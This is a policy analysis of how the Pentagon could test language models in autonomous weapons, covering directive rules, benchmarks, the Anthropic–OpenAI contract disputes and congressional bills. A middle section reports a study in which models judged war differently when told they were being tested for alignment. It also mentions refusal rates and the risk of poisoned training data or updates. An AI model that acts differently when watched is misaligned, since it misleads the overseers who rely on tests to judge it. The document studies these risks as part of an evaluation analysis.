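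Even a precise definition doesn't limit the inputs a model might receive. If a model divides text into pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 possible orders that are 20 pieces long. Nearly all of these are nonsense, but the rest include slang, half-finished sentences and orders that the operator corrects midway. Testers can try only a tiny sample, and they can learn little from it unless the model responds similarly to similar orders.

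Language models do not always give consistent answers when a prompt is reworded. An early study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), tested changes in prompt wording and scored pairs of written answers for inconsistency. Two example pairs from GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.15 and 0.83, where a higher score means less consistent. Newer models may be more consistent, but testers would still need to give each order in many wordings and with different accents and background noise.

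### Operating states

The directive requires tests of each new operating state. A language model's state arguably includes everything in its current conversation, since earlier messages can change how the model interprets later ones. There would be too many states to list, let alone the possible changes between them.

Models may also behave differently late in a long exchange. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions over many turns. All three chose some civilian targets. The average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The crises may have worsened by then, so the length of the exchange was not necessarily the cause, but a test that gave each model a single order would not have shown the increase.

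The practical solution is to define states for the whole weapon, such as searching and attacking, and let ordinary software control the changes between them. The model can request a change but not make one. Testers can then check that no output from the model causes a forbidden change.

### Training data and explanations

The directive calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the department's manual on operational testing of AI, says that testers should have access to the training data and the trained model, and should use test data that the developers have not seen.

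Companies that sell closed models rarely share their training data. Without it, testers cannot confirm that their test images were not in the training set, so a model might pass because it memorized the answers. New, secret test data largely solves this problem, since a photograph taken last week cannot have been in the training set of a model trained last year. But testing on new data does not reveal whether someone planted misleading examples in the training data.

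Asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for an audit. Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford cites earlier research showing that language models' explanations can omit cues that affected their answers. The directive calls only for "appropriate" transparency, so officials could accept a company's written summary of its data. They would then be taking the company's word for something testers are supposed to check under the manual.

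### Reprogramming and compression

Engineers can often change a general model's behavior by rewriting its instructions, without retraining it, which helps it meet the requirement for rapid reprogramming. But the new instructions could also change how it responds to orders it handled well before, so a quick fix still needs broad tests.

Engineers may also have to compress a model to fit it into a drone's computer, by storing its internal numbers less precisely. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on three small models that ran on a laptop. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 reduced the share of Llama-3.2-3B's recommendations that complied with the law of war from 31.0% to 7.5%, and Phi-3 Mini's from 35.0% to 12.0%. These models did poorly even before compression, so larger ones may lose less. But a test of the full model in a data center would not be good evidence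 about the compressed copy in a drone.

### Models that behave differently under test

Testing is useful only if a weapon behaves the same way in trials as in combat. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high or low values for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the basic prompt and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added.

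The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This change happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

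The experiment shows that a hint about a test's purpose can change both a model's answers and the apparent reasons for them. It does not show that the models secretly recognize tests, because the sentence nearly spelled out the kind of answer the tester wanted. The task was also far from anything a drone would do. A military trial could provide subtler hints, such as the coordinates of a known test range. Chupilkin recommends comparing tests whose purpose is disclosed with tests whose purpose is less obvious. Weapons testers could do this and then compare both with records from real operations.

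### Performance on military tasks

Li and colleagues also gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. They measured how often the models' recommendations complied with the law of war and how often the models refused to answer.

| Model | Compliant recommendations | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
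| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best result would be low for a weapon. A model that complied 92% of the time would have only about a 9% chance of completing the 29 flawless trials needed to rule out a 10% failure rate. However, the researchers built the scenarios around difficult legal dilemmas, which a drone with a narrow job might never face. The grading also has a weakness, because the three AI models that did it, using checklists written by legal experts, were among the nine being tested.

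The three closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the similarly violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union. A swarm interface with the same pattern of refusals could pass every trial in Nevada and then reject lawful orders in the Middle East. Testers would have to treat the region and the political sensitivity of an order as operating conditions, alongside weather and terrain.

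Planning is harder to test than targeting. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models ten fictional crises, each with 10 to 12 documents, and asked for the analysis that a military staff writes before it considers possible plans. Experts had written 1,257 requirements for the answers.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of them right. Across the models, the pass rate was 58% for points a document stated outright and 33% for points the models had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions, which a busy officer could easily overlook because nothing in the text is wrong. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's answers mid-sentence, including every answer about one of the crises.

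No human staff took the test, so it does not show whether officers would do better. Such work is also hard to grade. When four qualified planners judged the same 190 items, they split two against two on 26. The formula for the number of trials applies only if testers can tell a success from a failure. Testers can tell whether the drones attacked the two trucks the operator meant, but they often can't tell whether a plan was sound.

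### The cost of monthly updates

If a swarm must work in five kinds of terrain, by day and by night, with and without jamming, testers have 20 operating conditions to cover. Ruling out a 1% failure rate in each condition takes 299 trials without a failure, or 5,980 trials for one version of the model. If the company releases a new version every month and testers start again each time, they need 71,760 trials a year.

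| | One version | Twelve versions |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 5,980 | 71,760 |
| Time for one team at three trials a day | 5.5 years | 66 years |
| Cost if each trial destroys a $50,000 drone | $299 million | $3.6 billion |

Live trials on this scale are impractical, but many of the tests do not need a drone. Testers need only a recording and a computer to check how a model interprets a spoken order. If each test took 30 seconds, one computer could run all 71,760 in 25 days. Tests that depend on real cameras, radio links and explosives cannot be run that quickly.

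Testers could also spread 299 trials across all 20 conditions, about 15 in each. That would support a claim about the average failure rate, but it could hide a serious weakness. If the swarm failed 10% of the time in forests at night under jamming and never failed elsewhere, its overall failure rate would be only 0.5%, and it would have about a one in five chance of passing all 15 trials in that condition.

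In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon calls for a schedule with vendors that lets it deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It also asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The directive has no exception for this schedule, so a weapons program that could not finish its tests in 30 days would have to keep the older model.

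### When an update needs a new senior review

An update to an approved autonomous weapon can require another senior review if it substantially changes the "system algorithms". The directive does not define that phrase, and a retrained model could count as either a new algorithm or the old one.

The testing manual defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates an AI model when run on data. By that definition, retraining produces a new model but not a new algorithm. The directive seems to use the word more broadly, because it refers to reprogramming autonomy algorithms "on new input data". The broader reading makes more sense for a safety rule, since retraining can change which objects a drone attacks without changing the underlying method.

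A weapon with a new algorithm needs a new review only if it also falls outside the earlier approval, so the answer depends on how officials wrote that approval. The table applies this rule to an autonomous drone approved for hunting missile launchers.

| Change | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| The company fixes a security flaw, and the model's outputs stay the same | No |
| Engineers retrain the model on launchers under a new kind of netting | Probably not, if officials approved the drone with camouflage in mind |
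| A new generation of the model replaces the old one for the same task | Probably, unless the approval covered replacements that meet set limits |
| The new model also lets the drone attack supply trucks | Yes, because the intended targets have changed |

The third case will probably be the most common. Officials could handle it by setting a limit on how often the old and new models may disagree, then running both on the same test cases. Changing suppliers would deserve particular care. In Drinkall's simulations, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per crisis, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90 in the same job.

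### Official methods for testing generative AI

In August 2023 the Pentagon set up a task force to develop, evaluate and monitor generative AI tools, according to the *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) from its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). These tools produce text, images or other content. In December 2024 the CDAO released a toolkit to help the department follow its "Guidelines and Guardrails" memo on generative AI (*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024).

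The office has also run a pilot test of language models for military medicine, which found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic biases (DefenseScoop, 2025). The pilot was useful for finding faults, but it was not designed to measure how often a weapon would fail.

The largest gap is in the operational testing manual, which took effect two days before the toolkit's launch. It expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, and the department plans to update it when test procedures for them mature. A language model in a weapon must still go through the directive's tests, but testers cannot use this manual for the procedures. The manual would cover a simpler image recognizer trained on labeled pictures of launchers.

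Congress ordered a broader framework in Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act, which requires a Pentagon team to set performance standards, testing procedures and documentation rules for AI models, with levels of assessment based on the risk of each use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the framework is not due until June 2027 and that the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users in the department each year. They warn that this threshold could leave out powerful systems with few users. A model in an experimental swarm with 40 operators might be excluded, although the directive's own testing rules would still apply.

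The White House set a shorter deadline in section 5(f) of NSPM-11, which gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. The methods must cover how to keep high-security systems working properly over time. They may be classified, and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them in full. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

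NSPM-11 sets a demanding goal for these methods because it defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the directive's test is whether AI is robust according to its design requirements. A swarm interface tested only in English might satisfy the directive but not NSPM-11 if it behaved dangerously when someone shouted in another language. According to an analysis by CFR, a foreign policy think tank, a standard's value depends on how well it can be verified.

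### Four ways to make testing easier

Engineers can narrow the model's task by limiting the voice interface to a short list of commands and having ordinary software reject anything else. The software can also check that each target is inside the permitted area and show the operator which two trucks the model has picked. The model can still misunderstand an order, but there are fewer ways for the mistake to lead to an attack. However, a general model this restricted may offer little that a cheaper, specialized one does not.

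The department could freeze the version of a model by running its own copy, which the company cannot change between testing and combat. Chupilkin notes that models accessed through a company's servers can change without notice. NSPM-11 calls for contracts or other means to prevent material changes without the government's knowledge and approval. But a frozen model goes out of date, which conflicts with the need for rapid reprogramming. The military could update its office software monthly and its weapons once or twice a year, with a faster process for urgent fixes.

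**Testing the whole weapon.** The CDAO (2024) separates tests of a model alone, tests of the model inside a system, and realistic missions against realistic adversaries. Testing the layers separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. For example, 299 flawless trials might show that the model misreads fewer than 1% of orders. If operators then catch all 29 misreadings that testers deliberately insert, this suggests that they miss fewer than 10%. Together, these 328 trials support a rate of uncaught misreadings below 0.1%, with about 90% confidence. Showing this directly at 95% confidence would take 2,995 trials.

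The shortcut works only if operators catch the model's real mistakes as often as they catch the planted ones. They may not, because a model is most likely to confuse two trucks that look alike, and the operator may confuse those too.

**Monitoring the weapon in use.** The directive requires monitoring, and the manual adds automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version. These additions would suit general models, although the manual does not cover such models. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a September 2026 instruction that similarly requires continuous monitoring of performance benchmarks while AI is in operation. But monitoring finds many mistakes only after an attack. Jamming can also cut off the data, and an explosion can destroy the evidence of what the drone hit.

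### What company safety evaluations add

AI companies test new models before release, typically for dangerous knowledge, harmful behavior and resistance to manipulation. The Pentagon can use the results to learn about known weaknesses and decide which models are worth testing further. A company also knows its training data and methods better than any outside tester.

These evaluations cover at most the lowest of the CDAO's levels, the model by itself. They do not involve the weapon's sensors, its operators or an enemy trying to fool it. The version tested may also differ from the one in the weapon, because the company may test a full-sized model with its usual safeguards while the military uses a compressed copy with different instructions.

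The same result can count as a success in one kind of testing and a failure in the other. A company may treat a model's refusal to help with an attack as a success, but a drone that stops responding during an attack on a legitimate target has failed. A high refusal rate also does not show that a model's other answers are lawful. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but when it did answer, its answers complied with the law less often.

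## Company contracts and the directive

The directive binds the Pentagon, not its suppliers, so a weapons program that needs a company's help to meet the testing rules has to get it through a contract. The company can also use that contract to limit how the military uses its model. In early 2026, such limits led to a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and to an OpenAI agreement that cites Directive 3000.09 and its date.

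### What a program needs from its supplier

The directive has no standard contract terms for commercial models, but its duties imply what a program would need to ask for.

| What the program must do | What it could ask the company to supply |
|---|---|
| Test the weapon in realistic conditions | The exact version that troops will use, and permission to test it |
| Let relevant personnel audit data sources | Records of the training data |
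| Test changes after fielding | Advance notice of new versions, and the right to keep the old one in the meantime |
| Correct unintended behavior quickly | The right to retrain the model, or a deadline for the company to do it |
| Monitor the weapon in use | Logs of what the model received and produced |

Companies have commercial reasons to resist some of this, because their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes growing tension in late 2025 between the Pentagon and AI developers over intellectual property and over who decides how the military may use their systems.

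The Pentagon's arrangement for Claude met several of these needs. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and outside cloud providers evaluated each new version before approving it. They gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behavior with baselines and human answers. Anthropic responded to feedback but did not run or supervise the evaluations. Once installed, the model did not change, and Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see the military's prompts.

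Weapons testers would also want a fixed version like this. But these evaluations covered only the model, so a weapon that used it would still need the tests the directive requires.

### The "any lawful use" instruction

A company's terms can forbid uses that both the law and Pentagon policy allow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to end this in his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the memo as requiring the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

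The instruction restricts what companies may forbid, but it did not cancel the directive, which still binds the Pentagon's own staff. Defense One (2026) therefore went too far, in the case of weapons, when it took the instruction to mean that military AI need only meet the legal standard for the use of force in general, rather than a special, higher one.

Agreeing to any lawful use weakens a company's position if the Pentagon breaks its own rules. Suppose a military service fielded a drone that selects its own targets, but skipped the required senior review. That would violate the directive but not necessarily any law, so the company might have no contractual ground for objecting.

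### The dispute with Anthropic

By January 2026 Anthropic had loosened its terms for military users to allow, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The two uses it still prohibited were mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon had accepted these limits for some time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a security clearance for top secret work and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

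The conflict began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He acknowledged that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier if it preferred.

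The Pentagon objected mainly to a company having any say over operations. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. If his account is accurate, the proposal would have been useless in an emergency such as a missile attack.

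Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link the question to the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before it acted that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

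The government's argument does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. The America First Policy Institute contends in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. The institute also wants decisions about war to stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

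### What the Pentagon did

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

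Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated the company a risk under two procurement laws, and the department ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

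The removal took until the fall. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's rapid switch to other companies' models. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including for the intelligence analysis Claude had done in Maven.

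### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law at issue, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and Lin found no evidence of such a risk. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but noted that the department is free to choose another supplier.

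The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on September 25 under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority read the act to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

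In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the act is about subversion and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The exclusion therefore stands for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

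Both cases depend on procurement law and the Constitution, but they also raise a problem for testing under the directive. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. After evidence that the company had no such access, the Pentagon instead cited the danger of a "poisoned" update. The D.C. Circuit accepted that new versions of Claude give Anthropic continuing influence, because the Pentagon cannot use models that stay "trapped in amber".

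Lin pointed out that the record did not explain why the department's own tests would miss a harmful change. If those tests would miss sabotage in a new version of Claude, they might also miss an accidental fault in a competitor's model. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published excerpts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added stronger language on surveillance on March 2. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on March 3, citing Axios, that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revised version.

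The table compares OpenAI's published terms with Anthropic's earlier ones.

| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy "requires human control" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data |
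| Where the model runs | On systems the company cannot access | In the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs |
| How the company can enforce its limits | Through the contract only | Through the contract, its safety software and cleared staff |

OpenAI's stated policy bars anyone from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is narrower, prohibiting this only where law or Pentagon policy requires "human control". The directive's general rule calls for appropriate human judgment, and the United States has long resisted replacing "judgment" with "control".

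The prohibition would still apply to a semi-autonomous weapon. Its operators must keep control over selecting targets, so letting an OpenAI model choose them would break Pentagon policy and therefore the contract. But if senior officials had approved the same weapon as autonomous, policy would no longer require an operator to choose each target, and the clause might permit OpenAI's model to do so.

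OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such a weapon would need a model on board. But a drone with a working data link could attack targets chosen by a model in a distant data center. Cloud deployment does prevent a drone from using OpenAI's model to keep choosing targets after jamming cuts the link.

### What the reference to the directive does

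The contract requires rigorous verification, validation and testing for any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, per "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)". OpenAI says the military must keep to the current standards even if it later changes them, because the contract refers to policies "as they exist today".

This reading is reasonable for testing, because a date normally identifies one version of a document, and a drafter who wanted to follow later versions could have added "as amended". But "per" may only mean that the directive is the source of the duty, in which case the Pentagon could argue that the duty changes when the directive does. Other parts of the contract might settle the question, but OpenAI has not published them.

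On OpenAI's reading of the contract, the 2023 rules would serve as a minimum for weapons that use its model. If the pending update dropped the requirement to test weapons against realistic countermeasures, those weapons would still need the tests. The contract also would not excuse the Pentagon from following its new policy if the update made testing stricter.

That minimum would not cover the whole directive, because the published sentence on testing does not mention the senior review, the rule on human judgment, or the limits on time and area. The prohibition on directing autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, which more naturally means the policy in force when the military uses the model. The Pentagon could therefore abolish the senior review without contradicting the sentence on testing.

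The sentence also differs from the directive it cites. It calls for testing to "ensure" that systems perform as intended, which is closer to the directive's 2012 wording than to the 2023 wording, "sufficient confidence". It also refers to "systems" rather than "weapon systems", so OpenAI could argue that the sentence covers an unarmed scout drone. The Pentagon could reply that the citation limits the sentence to what the directive covers.

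Mostly, though, the clause restates a duty the Pentagon already has. It also allows someone outside the department to act on a violation. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, a remedy the directive does not give companies. That remedy may be hard to use, because the published excerpts do not give OpenAI a right to see a weapon's test results.

Comparable contract language from the Pentagon's other AI suppliers does not appear to be public. *AI AND THE DOD*, posted by garymarklevin, reproduces what seems to be a Pentagon announcement. It refers to developers that allow "the full and effective use of their capabilities" for the department's missions. That suggests the companies set few limits, but the contracts would be needed to confirm it.

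### NSPM-11 and control over a deployed model

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, is meant to stop companies from disabling or degrading systems the military depends on, or from materially changing them without the government's approval.

This policy affects different kinds of company limits differently. A promise not to use a model for a certain purpose does not interfere with the software. The limits on Claude were of this kind, although Anthropic could still influence later versions through training. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that check for forbidden uses. An updated classifier that blocked requests the old one allowed could degrade a system in the middle of an operation.

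OpenAI's published arrangement therefore gives the company more technical control over a deployed model than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement, which suggests that its disagreement with Anthropic was largely about the contract terms. The D.C. Circuit also treated Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term as the reason for the exclusion. However, OpenAI made its agreement before the memorandum, so the Pentagon may seek tighter restrictions on such updates in later contracts.

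For weapons, the rule on changes supports the directive by helping to keep the tested version in use. But under a strict rule, a company that discovered a dangerous fault would need the government's approval before fixing it. A contract could therefore require immediate notice of serious faults and give the military a fast way to test and install a correction.

According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. A supplier that refused once in a negotiation would not clearly meet that description, but one that kept blocking authorized uses might.

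### Does Pentagon policy make company limits redundant?

OpenAI says it is confident that its models will not power autonomous weapons, partly because of existing law and Pentagon policy. A supporter of "any lawful use" could go further and argue that company limits add nothing, because the directive already requires human judgment, realistic tests and, for some weapons, senior approval. The supporter could add that if Claude is too unreliable to choose targets, it should fail those tests, and that officials can weigh military need and classified evidence, which a company may not know about.

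This argument is strongest on reliability, Amodei's stated concern about weapons, but it does not cover everything Anthropic prohibited. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare is stricter than the directive, which lets officials approve autonomous weapons. The directive also does not cover domestic surveillance, so any protection there has to come from other rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that NSPM-11 bans unauthorized or unlawful surveillance of US citizens, but this does not address Amodei's complaint that the law itself is out of date.

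The other objection is that the Pentagon can change or waive its policy. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and Trump has already ordered a revision of the whole directive. Hegseth's January strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Because the directive is policy, not statute, the board could potentially waive its testing rules. There is no public sign that it has done so.

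Company limits can also change. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and any company may relax its terms to win a contract. Anthropic was also unable to tell whether the military was following its terms, and other companies may have the same problem. Voters cannot remove a chief executive whose limits they think are wrong.

A company limit can still be useful as a second check because it does not fail for the same reasons as the directive. In an emergency, officials might waive the senior review for a drone that uses a commercial model to choose targets. If the contract prohibited this use, they would still have to negotiate with the company or find another model. If the contract allowed any lawful use, the company could warn them that the model was not ready, but it could not use the contract to stop them.

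## What Congress has required and what it is considering

Congress has so far left the directive's content to the Pentagon and required information about how officials use it. It sets these requirements mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law that sets defense policy. Several proposals for the 2027 act would regulate the weapons themselves and some of the AI that helps choose targets.

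### The reporting laws in force

Three successive defense acts have each added a reporting duty, as Basumallik and colleagues describe:

- The 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, covering what changed and why.
- Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver of the senior review.
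- Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver.

All this information goes to the congressional defense committees, which are the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees. If the Pentagon finished the update President Trump ordered but kept it secret, these committees should still hear about it within a month.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, available in AGORA, requires each waiver notice to give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long officials expect the waiver to last. It also added legal reviews to the annual reports. The section has no end date and applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon would still have to comply if it replaced Directive 3000.09.

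The notice must be unclassified, but the Secretary of Defense can add a classified annex. Section 1061 does not require anyone to publish the notice, so the public may learn of a waiver only if a committee or the Pentagon releases the notice.

If the Deputy Secretary waives the review for an armed drone on March 1, for an expected six months, the committees must receive notice by March 31, when troops may already have used the drone for weeks. If the waiver runs past September, the law does not clearly require a second notice. Basumallik and colleagues recommend updates on extended and open-ended waivers, because later annual reports might omit a waiver from an earlier year.

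The notice law, section 1061, covers only waivers "under" the directive. If the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board used its separate power to set aside the directive's testing rules, officials could argue that the law did not require them to tell Congress. The law also does not cover an official's finding that a weapon is exempt from the senior review. Most weapons with autonomous functions probably never go through that review, so the committees could receive every required waiver notice and still know little about how the Pentagon classifies those weapons.

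### The proposals for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 act by 18 votes to 9 on June 10, 2026, according to Breaking Defense (2026). That version's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, along with substantial parts of a bill by Democratic senator Mark Kelly.

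The Senate Armed Services Committee says in its summary that the bill would put the Pentagon's review process for "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities" into law. The relevant headings in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) are section 1647, on policy for acquiring such systems, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force.

A House subcommittee proposal, Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would instead require the Pentagon to revise the directive and related policies within a year. It lists the subjects the new policies must address but lets the department decide most of their content.

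Kelly's own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682; U.S. Senate, 2026), is stricter than either in some respects.

### What human judgment would mean

The Senate committee's bill keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to:

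- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or stop the use of force
- include fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control
- give the people in charge adequate monitoring data
- keep records of target selection data and logic

Taken literally, the second requirement would rule out some weapons the directive allows. A drone that searches for radars for hours without a data link cannot receive an order to stop. Kelly's bill has a nearly identical list, but it requires supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design", and the whole list applies "to the maximum extent practicable". A program office could therefore argue that a stop button was not appropriate for a drone designed to work without communications. The Arms Control Association's summary of the Senate list mentions no such qualifiers, but the association also concludes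 that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, so the list is unlikely to imply a ban on unsupervised ones.

The duty to keep records may have the larger practical effect. After a mistaken attack, investigators could see what the software detected, what it recommended and what the operator did. Kelly's bill expressly requires records detailed enough for this kind of review. A language model's explanations would be an unreliable record of its "decision logic", but a simple log of inputs, outputs and operator actions would still help investigators tell software errors from human ones.

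Kelly's proposal would also require regular tests of whether operators can identify targets and assess threats manually, so that they can still fight if the autonomous system fails or becomes unreliable. It would let operators report doubts about a weapon's reliability or interface "without fear of reprisal".

### Who would approve and test weapons

The Senate committee's bill would write the review process into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from abolishing the review by revising the directive. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the bill does not directly address the existing waiver for urgent military need. The Pentagon could argue that the waiver is part of the process Congress adopted. An opponent could reply that a directive cannot excuse the department from a statute, so the waiver disappears unless Congress writes it into the law. Negotiators could prevent this dispute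 by adding a sentence to the bill that either keeps or ends the waiver.

Kelly's bill would bar the Pentagon from fielding certain autonomous weapons unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certified that they allowed ultimate human responsibility and had passed tests. The bill has no waiver provision. The director's review would have to include an independent "red team", a group that plays the enemy and tries to defeat the weapon through jamming, spoofing and other manipulation.

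This certification would be an addition to the senior review, not a replacement for it.

The certification would apply to weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision". That wording could exclude an attack drone that can operate only with a supervisor, even though the directive requires senior review for such a drone. The word "capable" could also bring in drones that can choose targets but count as semi-autonomous under the directive only because nobody intends to use that ability. This would close a loophole, but it could also start arguments about whether ordinary homing missiles are covered.

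The bill would also require retesting after "any significant software update or change in operational environment". This is stricter than the directive, which calls for appropriate tests of changes. It would be hard to meet for a weapon whose AI model changed every few months. The operational test office, which the 2025 reorganization shrank, would be responsible for the work. If Congress made the office's certificate mandatory without restoring its staff, certification might be delayed, or the director might approve weapons after a shallow review.

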